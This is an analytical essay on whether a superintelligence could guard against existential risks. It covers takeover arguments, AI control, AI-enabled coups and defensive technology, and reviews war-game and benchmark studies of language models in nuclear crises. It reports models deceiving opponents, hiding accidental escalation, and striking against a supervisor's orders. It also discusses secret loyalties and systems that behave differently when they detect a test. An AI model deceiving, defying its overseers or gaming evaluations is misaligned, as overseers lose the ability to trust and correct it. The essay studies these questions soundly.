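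Superintelligence can't remove other existential threats if one of them kills everyone first. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that one capable fanatic could do this with biological weapons while the risk from them remains unmitigated. It adds that advances in computing on the way to superintelligence might increase this danger by making people better at biotechnology. This is a problem for the order-of-arrival argument, which treats the two technologies as separate. If weaker AI systems help people to design pathogens, speeding up AI might also bring the biological threat forward.

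Rivals may not accept the protection either. In 2003, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The state that controlled them might regard their use as the end of the nuclear threat, but its rivals would lose their second-strike capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A government that wanted to protect the whole world would therefore have to convince its rivals that it would not use the superintelligence against them, perhaps by sharing control of it.

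The last premise, that these problems persist because people aren't intelligent enough to solve them, fits some threats better than others. It is plausible for self-replicating machines, because nobody knows how to build a defence against them. It is less plausible for asteroids, where the obstacles were attention and funding. In 2002, Bostrom thought more money for existing sky surveys would be a fairly cheap way to reduce that risk, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks.

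He also described reducing existential risk as a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. A superintelligence might make protection cheaper or find a fairer way to share the cost. But if governments already know what to do and still refuse to pay, better advice might not persuade them.

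## The case that superintelligence is not the answer

People who reject superintelligence as a protector do so for three reasons, which partly conflict. Some think it would be so capable, and so hard to align, that it would kill everyone. Others doubt that more intelligence would remove most threats. Still others worry that a working protector would give its owner permanent power. Someone who expects a superintelligence to outwit all of humanity can hardly also believe that trained people are already close to the limits of forecasting and persuasion. It is therefore a mistake to treat the objections as if each strengthened the others.

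### Superintelligence as the largest threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2008 that AI with the right goals could reduce global risk, now argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reason roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they can't read its goals from the numbers.
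2. Many different goals would produce the same high scores in training, so the system will probably end up with one that nobody intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence would almost certainly have a use for the energy and matter that people need, and a reason to stop people interfering.
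4. It would win the conflict.
5. Its makers could not learn from the mistake, because nobody would survive it.

Hopes for a protective superintelligence also depend on something like the fourth step. Bostrom expected in 2003 that a superintelligence could safely disarm a nuclear power, but a system able to do that could presumably also defeat its makers.

The best reply concerns the last step and is essentially Agar's point that engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system too weak to take over is in a different position from one that could, so good behaviour in the first is weak evidence of how the second would behave. How much the lessons carry over is an empirical question that nobody can yet test on a superintelligence.

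In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) also argue that people can control an AI system without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Operators can limit what a system has access to and monitor what it does. This approach is plausible for an AI that writes code or filters radar data. Such controls help much less with an AI guardian of humanity, because it couldn't disarm states or police every laboratory without a great deal of power.

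Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) replies that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It disclaims any expertise in AI, and its point about volition misses the book's argument, which requires only a system that steers effectively towards some outcome, whether or not it is conscious.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts all large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. If diplomacy fails, they want states to destroy illegal data centres. Attacking one that belonged to a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that superintelligence is supposed to prevent.

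### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a milder demand on 22 October 2025. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so.

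The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures in a newsletter.

The signatories don't all read the text the same way. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, and it names nobody to judge whether scientists have reached a consensus.

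The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That claim goes slightly further than the poll, which found that 5% support the present unregulated development.

A critic could accept both conditions and still doubt that a prohibition would hold. The Statement gives no method of enforcement, and if one state stopped while another secretly continued, the state that stopped might face a superintelligence built by the less careful government. This objection is serious, but it is as much a reason to work on verification as to race, and it does not show that the winner of a race could control what it had built.

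### Wang's warning about control

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave a similar warning in his essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*, published on 22 November 2026. VOA quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He is equally doubtful about controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* (2026) reports that he calls it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve.

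Wang believes that AI can give everyone more agency if the industry departs from its "default path", and he does not ask for a ban. The newspaper notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on that path. In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cites Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improvement. Representative Yassamin Ansari drew a stronger conclusion from the essay and called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

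As evidence that the moment is close, Wang cites a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic says he found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Free Press Journal, Scientific American reports that independent mathematicians think the proof is almost certainly valid. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is much weaker evidence about strategic judgement, because nobody can check whether a rival's mobilisation is a bluff the way mathematicians can check a proof line by line.

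### Whether intelligence is the missing ingredient

Wang thinks AI no longer lacks intelligence but still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that the remaining obstacles are not a lack of intelligence, but they expect these obstacles to take decades to overcome.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also counts as normal. It regards the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. It argues that a new AI method has an effect only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of factories that replaced their steam engines with electric generators and at first gained little. The benefits came some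 40 years later, after owners had reorganised the factory floor around the assembly line.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, a skill that bears directly on strategic decisions, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. A chess computer gains a great deal by calculating further ahead than a person can, but they think good forecasting teams already come close to the irreducible error, which no amount of thought can remove.

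The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows what this means. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the chance of an event on the available evidence is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose that the chance of an attack is 30%. A team that says 40% has an expected score of 0.22, while a superintelligence that reasons perfectly and says 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which is barely better. Better evidence would help far more in this example. If it let the superintelligence sort such cases into two-thirds where the chance was 5% and one-third where it was 80%, the expected score would improve to about 0.085.

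Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data would reduce forecasting error. Their critic Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes tools and training and is not fixed by biology. They and Alexander therefore disagree about whether a superintelligence could find signals in the evidence that a trained team with good software would miss. By the usual definition of superintelligence it could, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor reject that definition.

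*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are failing, but that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's views on policy more than elite debaters did. This result counts against the spirit of the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it as worded, because agreeing with a policy is not the same as acting against one's own interests.

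### Threats that persist because interests conflict

Many dangers continue even though people know how to reduce them. The United States and Russia let New START expire despite decades of experience inspecting each other's missiles. A superintelligence could draft a better treaty, but both governments would still have to want one. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more mundane example in American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock the hope that AI will magically remove the faults of human institutions.

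This objection is convincing when two sides want incompatible things. It is less convincing when the obstacle is that they cannot commit to an agreement, as Fearon describes, because a very capable AI might make verification much easier. The objection therefore points to a limit on what a superintelligence could achieve by giving advice, but has little bearing on one powerful enough to impose a settlement.

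Slow adoption can also hinder defence more than attack. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. A terrorist could use a new capability at once, while hospitals and armies might take years to adopt the defence against it. If so, very capable AI could make the world more dangerous for a time, even if it eventually made it safer. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a related argument that AI is not a normal technology, because cars changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses.

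Narayanan has narrowed his position in response to the results of 2026, but he has not abandoned it. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In his July 2026 keynote, he said it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In September, he wrote that human control could break down with a fully closed loop of self-improvement, and that such a loop would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He still thinks the loop would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks are external. *At a glance*, a list of his and Kapoor's main essays, runs to August 2026 and includes no retraction of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

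### A guardian nobody could remove

The owner of a superintelligence might use it to seize power, even if it was aligned and effective against other threats. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many people, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that check.

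Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. A head of government could build an AI workforce that obeys only him. Developers could hide a secret loyalty in a system that other institutions later adopt, or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a coup and develop weapons. The first two dangers could obviously arise in strategic defence, since a system that commands a country's forces has most of what it needs to take over.

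Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, loses a war, or loses the support of those around him. A superintelligence could keep enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, and it would have no foreign rivals if it had disarmed them. The abilities it would need to protect people would also help it oppress them, since a system that can stop 99.99% of attempts to build a secret weapon can probably stop most attempts to organise a revolt.

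The usual remedy is to divide control. Suppose five independent bodies hold keys to the guardian. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of failing to approve a justified action. The table shows the trade-off.

| Keys needed | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse it | Chance that it acts when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
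| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 77% |

The figures that make three keys of five look like a good compromise are invented, and they depend on the bodies failing independently. One faction might capture several bodies, or a persuasive superintelligence might win over all five.

Defenders of superintelligence can also reply that refusing to build it doesn't prevent AI-enabled coups, since weaker systems might be enough. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards rather than a ban, including audits for secret loyalties and rules against AI systems helping with coups. A commenter on their post adds that someone who seized power with AI would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, because he would have to trust the system and would have few people to check it.

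A superintelligence could also end up in charge without a coup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), opposes handing control to a superintelligence but thinks that, once one exists, strong forces will push towards a handover and every known alternative will look worse in some way. He concludes that it would be close to insane to keep building a superintelligence without a good plan for what to do if it turned out to be aligned.

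### Narrower tools and defensive technologies

Some of the benefits might be available without a guardian. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up particular applications of AI instead of waiting for them to appear. It describes three groups:

- tools for understanding, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers
- tools for coordination, such as negotiators that can process each side's secrets in confidence, or AI arms inspectors that can't leak what they see
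- tools against specific risks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing AI models against theft, and automating research on AI safety

Forethought suggests collecting specialised training data, building tests that developers can use as targets, and persuading AI companies to give these projects computing power. Gaining a few months might matter if it brought a defence into use before the corresponding threat arrived. This approach is Bostrom's differential technological development on a much shorter timescale. Anyone can start on it alone, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually needs wide agreement.

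Forethought doesn't present the tools as a substitute for superintelligence, and several of them would help humanity survive its arrival. It also warns that tools for coordination could help a small clique hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. The arms inspector that checks compliance with a treaty could also help a government watch its opponents.

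Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives more weight to that danger. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make attack harder without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software, cleaner indoor air and local energy supplies. One of his examples of a place that favours defence is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent.

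Several modest defences can add up to a strong one. If four independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, together they stop 99.99%, since only 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, get through. Policing alone would have to achieve the same rate in Bostrom's example of easy nuclear bombs. But real layers often share weaknesses, and a clever attacker will look for them. The approach suits threats that many small barriers can slow down, such as pathogens and computer intrusions. No such set of barriers exists against a large nuclear attack. The most useful tools there would help governments verify agreements and avoid mistakes, but only if the governments wanted to use them.

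Defensive tools also offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which might find a way around anything that less intelligent designers had built. Buterin seems to accept this. In a 2025 sequel, he suggested requiring large AI chips to get weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running, so that the world's available computing power could be cut by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Relying on narrower tools therefore probably requires something like the Statement's prohibition as well.

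The boundary between narrow tools and superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because useful tools may not stay narrow. A system that could automate alignment research would have to be very good at AI research in general, and a laboratory would need that same ability to build a superintelligence. The Statement's organisers define superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A government that bought the best available AI systems for forecasting, negotiation, inspection and programming, and connected them, might end up with a superintelligence without having decided to build one.

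## How AI systems have performed in simulated crises and forecasting

Researchers have tested existing AI systems in simulated nuclear crises, though nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence would handle a real one. Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. They often escalate in simulations, but how often depends heavily on the simulation's rules and the wording of the questions. Forecasting is in some ways a fairer test of their judgement, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

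### Early simulations

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries, which could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade one another or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation early on. Most also made rare violent or nuclear moves, although peaceful actions were more common. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

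Max Lamparth and colleagues had more than a hundred national security experts play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same game, which had no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also played much the same way whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

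Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues asked models for advice in a military crisis and found that rewording the question, or just asking it again, could change the advice. Xu and colleagues later tested models' obedience in a simulation. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

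### Payne's tournament

The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much longer simulation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

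On each turn, a model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and other cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the value assigned to each, which was between −95 and 1,000. The use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, began at 450.

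Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a nuclear warning, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
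| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |

The nuclear percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, with each game a model played against itself counting twice. The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to expect a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other.

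GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. In games without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

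No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of choices. Nuclear pressure seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear action of any kind, including a threat, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. After tactical nuclear use, it did so 18% of the time, or 14% by another count in the same paper.

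The models could also engage in calculated deception. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it went further than announced 60% to 70% of the time. When an accident caused escalation, no model told its opponent that it was unintended, although the instructions included this as something to consider. Opponents then tended to treat accidents as deliberate, an error Jervis also found in human leaders.

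### What the 95% figure means

Newspapers widely reported the tournament's 95% figure, but often described it wrongly. The paper gives this figure for the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for the share with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly explains the second as at least one tactical strike in 20 of 21 games. The remaining game must be GPT-5.2's against itself, since neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns.

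Neither meaning supports the claim by AI Frontiers that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The two sides made about 650 choices. In one of his tables, Payne counts 28 choices at or above the tactical level that came before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. The 95% figure counts games, and a game with dozens of choices is included if it has a single nuclear strike.

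The count of games with tactical use may be slightly too high. It appears to include every game in which a side reached 450 or more, but two of the actions above that level are threats to destroy cities. Payne says models made such threats three times when nobody had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed, the count would still include those games as nuclear use.

Other accounts contain plainer mistakes. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games and says that no model chose all-out war, although Gemini did. *Shall we play a game?*, Payne's (2026) summary for general readers, reports Gemini's choice correctly but applies the 25% de-escalation rate to tactical nuclear use alone.

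### How the rules encouraged escalation

Payne's scoring discouraged restraint. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two actions was larger. A lead of five points won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory, and the victory rules did not reward it for avoiding war. In 1962, by contrast, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and both leaders could regard the result as better than fighting.

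Nuclear war also had milder consequences in the game than it would in real life. Nuclear strikes destroyed military forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which made the first strike more valuable. The game didn't show the models the scores, but it did show changes in the territorial balance, so they could learn what worked.

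Suppose that a model is certain to lose unless it escalates, and that escalating gives it a 30% chance of victory, a 60% chance of defeat and a 10% chance of all-out war. Let victory be worth 1, defeat −1 and all-out war −W. Escalation is worth

0.3 − 0.6 − 0.1W

which is better than certain defeat (−1) whenever W is less than 7. A leader who thinks all-out war would be a hundred times as bad as defeat should accept the defeat. But if the only thing that counts is winning, W is 1 and the leader should escalate. A deadline makes defeat certain, so it would push any player who cared only about winning towards a last-minute nuclear gamble.

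The instructions also encouraged aggression. In the first-strike scenario, both leaders read that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another scenario, defeat would mean the overthrow of the government, and the instructions included the line "all options must be considered". One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, so a model playing him may have been acting the part. Payne points out that the models kept their distinctive styles when they changed sides. That is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but the rules could still have made all of them more aggressive.

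The rules alone can't explain all of the behaviour. GPT-5.2 played the same game against itself without either side using a nuclear weapon. Claude never went beyond threatening cities, even though a further step might have won it more territory. When the first-strike scenario opened, Claude reasoned that its intelligence reports might be wrong and that acting on them could start the nuclear exchange it was trying to prevent. It won that game. Its reasoning was close to Petrov's in 1983.

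The effect of the deadline is less certain than the change in GPT-5.2's results suggests, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects, but he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when the scenario urged it to strike first. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

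Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also blame the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war after it begins, and officials' private doubts seldom reach the public record. A model that imitates this writing would sound more willing to fight than the people who wrote it. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but have not tested it.

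Payne suspects that the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 more restrained and that deadlines overcame this restraint. Panda and Reddie instead describe his hypothesis as a claim that this training makes models escalate. Only AI companies have the information needed to test either version.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues used written scenarios instead of a game, which avoided the problem of victory rules. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation. The rest were about arms control, getting nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from getting them. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. They gave every version to eight models five times each and collected 380,560 responses.

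In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's responses, and Claude made none.

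GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so they can be roughly compared. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns, it would have used them in about 28% of such games (1 − 0.98^16). It actually used them in 64% of its appearances. Part of the difference between the studies therefore comes from counting games instead of answers. The rest probably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios, and from the way one move provokes another in a long crisis.

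For anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser, the benchmark's most worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of questions. An officer who asked DeepSeek once would not know whether asking again would produce very different advice.

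The content of the scenario still affected GLM's answers. If GLM had chosen nuclear options 23% of the time regardless of the scenario, its five answers would have mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options for about 73% of questions, but they did so for only 34%. Some of the remaining variation comes from temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words partly random. Lowering it would make repeated answers more alike, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that for most of their models, rewording a question could cause more inconsistency than this randomness did.

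The choice of country also made a large difference. When North Korea was the decision-maker, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time on average, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and suggesting a nuclear strike had less effect, changing the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The models may be biased against North Korea, or they may be giving each country advice that fits its position and policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small follow-up with China as the decision-maker, a quarter of the responses mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

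Nobody can mark the models' recommendations right or wrong, because nobody knows the correct answers. A threat might stop one opponent and provoke another, and each historical crisis happened only once, so there is no record of how other responses would have turned out. Experts disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about how bad defeat would be compared with nuclear war, which is a matter of judgement rather than prediction. Jensen and colleagues therefore measure how the answers vary without claiming that any of them is right. However, if a model recommends both restraint and a nuclear threat in exactly the same situation, at least one recommendation is poor unless the two options are about equally good. A model can also be consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

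Caution in a crisis did not predict caution elsewhere. All eight models almost always advised states not to acquire nuclear weapons. Yet Claude, which was among the least forceful models in a crisis, refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The format may partly explain this, because models could only cooperate or refuse. In the follow-up, where they could reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation, as a real adviser often would.

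### Whether people would do better

Payne had no human players for comparison and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers, so neither study can show that AI is more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The fairest test would be to have people play Payne's game under the same rules. If they also used nuclear weapons in most games, the AI models' behaviour would be due more to the game than to the models themselves.

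Past war games with human players give mixed evidence about how willing people are to use nuclear weapons. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American Cold War games and found that officials and military officers were generally reluctant to use them. But Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game in 1983 that involved the real defence secretary, is said to have ended in a nuclear war that would have killed hundreds of millions. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* describes SIGNAL, an online game designed to test whether people are more likely to use nuclear weapons that are more specialised. SIGNAL can involve many more players than a traditional war game, but its rules differ from Payne's, so the results would not be directly comparable.

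Panda and Reddie argue that war games exist mainly to study how people think under pressure, and that we can learn only about language models from games between them. This is a good objection to using such games to predict what human leaders will do, but it is less of a problem here, because the question is how AI would behave if governments relied on it.

Payne doubts that the real-world taboo on nuclear weapons is as strong as it looks. People have had only about 80 years to observe it, and if it had failed in a crisis, there might be nobody left to study it. He also suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev in 1962.

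### Forecasting and planning

AI systems have done better at forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ForecastBench test had a Brier score of about 0.10, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored about 0.08. Based on the trend at the time, the institute expected AI to match them around late 2026. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. An AI system reportedly won the Cup in 2026.

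If that win reflects a lasting lead, it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A single tournament can't establish a lasting lead, because luck affects the ranking and the best human teams may not have entered. The scoring also rewards forecasters who answer every question and keep their answers up to date, which is easier for a program than for a person with other work. Still, that constant updating would be useful to an intelligence agency watching dozens of possible crises.

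Forecasts that are good on average can still fail in the rare cases that matter most. In Payne's tournament, Claude's predictions of its opponents' moves were close about two-thirds of the time. Near the end of one game with a deadline, Claude took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A forecaster who learned only from past behaviour would have made the same mistake. Forecasting tournaments contain few questions about such events because leaders seldom face a choice between defeat and nuclear war.

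The US Air Force has tested AI that proposes ways to attack targets with the available aircraft and weapons. After one trial in 2025, a general said that the software produced options in seconds, far faster than the human planners, but that some of its plans would not have worked. The Air Force later reported that the best software in another trial was faster than people and more often right. Experts can check such plans fairly easily, for example by confirming that an aircraft has enough fuel and carries a suitable weapon, but nobody can check in the same way whether the attack should happen at all.

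### What might carry over to a superintelligence

Some of these weaknesses might disappear in a far more capable system. A superintelligence would presumably not change its mind because someone reordered the options, and it might notice when an opponent's past restraint was no longer a good guide. The models in these studies are already dated. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and Payne expected newer models to replace all three soon. Published replications with newer models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the same patterns persist.

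Greater ability would not necessarily bring restraint. Claude won the most games in Payne's tournament and also reached the level of tactical nuclear use most often. A superintelligence with the same goal of winning territory might find more effective ways to frighten or deceive its opponent. If it gave enough weight to avoiding nuclear war, it might use the same ability to find a settlement that people had missed. The experiments show that a system's behaviour depends heavily on the goals its designers choose, but not which goals a future system would have.

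The models may also have treated these crises as fiction. A model that launches missiles in a story about two invented states might refuse to do so in reality. A superintelligence would probably recognise that a crisis was simulated, so its restraint or aggression there would not be strong evidence of what it would do with real weapons.

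## Whether a superintelligence could be shown to be reliable beforehand

A government would want better evidence than war games can give before it let a superintelligence make strategic defence decisions. Engineers have long known that testing can't show that complex software has an extremely low error rate. Test results would be even weaker evidence if the system could tell a test from a real crisis, because it might behave differently in each.

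### How rare false alarms would have to be

Early warning shows how demanding the standard is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has a 1% chance each year of coming under nuclear attack. Its warning system detects 99% of attacks and also gives a false alarm once every ten years. In an average year it produces 0.0099 true alarms (0.01 × 0.99) and 0.1 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is

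0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.1)

or about 9%. A leader who retaliated on the strength of an alarm alone would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though the system misses only one attack in a hundred. Detecting the hundredth attack as well would barely help. The false alarms have to become much rarer.

| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Failure-free testing needed to show this rate |
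|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1% | 3 system-years |
| One in 10 years | 9% | 30 system-years |
| One in 100 years | 50% | 300 system-years |
| One in 1,000 years | 91% | 3,000 system-years |
| One in 10,000 years | 99% | 30,000 system-years |

A system-year is one copy of the system running for one year. If false alarms occur at random at a yearly rate f, the chance of seeing none in T system-years is e^(−fT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than f, a tester must see no false alarms for long enough that this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/f system-years. Running 100 copies at once would cut the wait in the bottom row from 30,000 years to 300, but only if the copies faced different conditions, since identical software makes the same mistake given the same input. A single false alarm during the test would raise that row's requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

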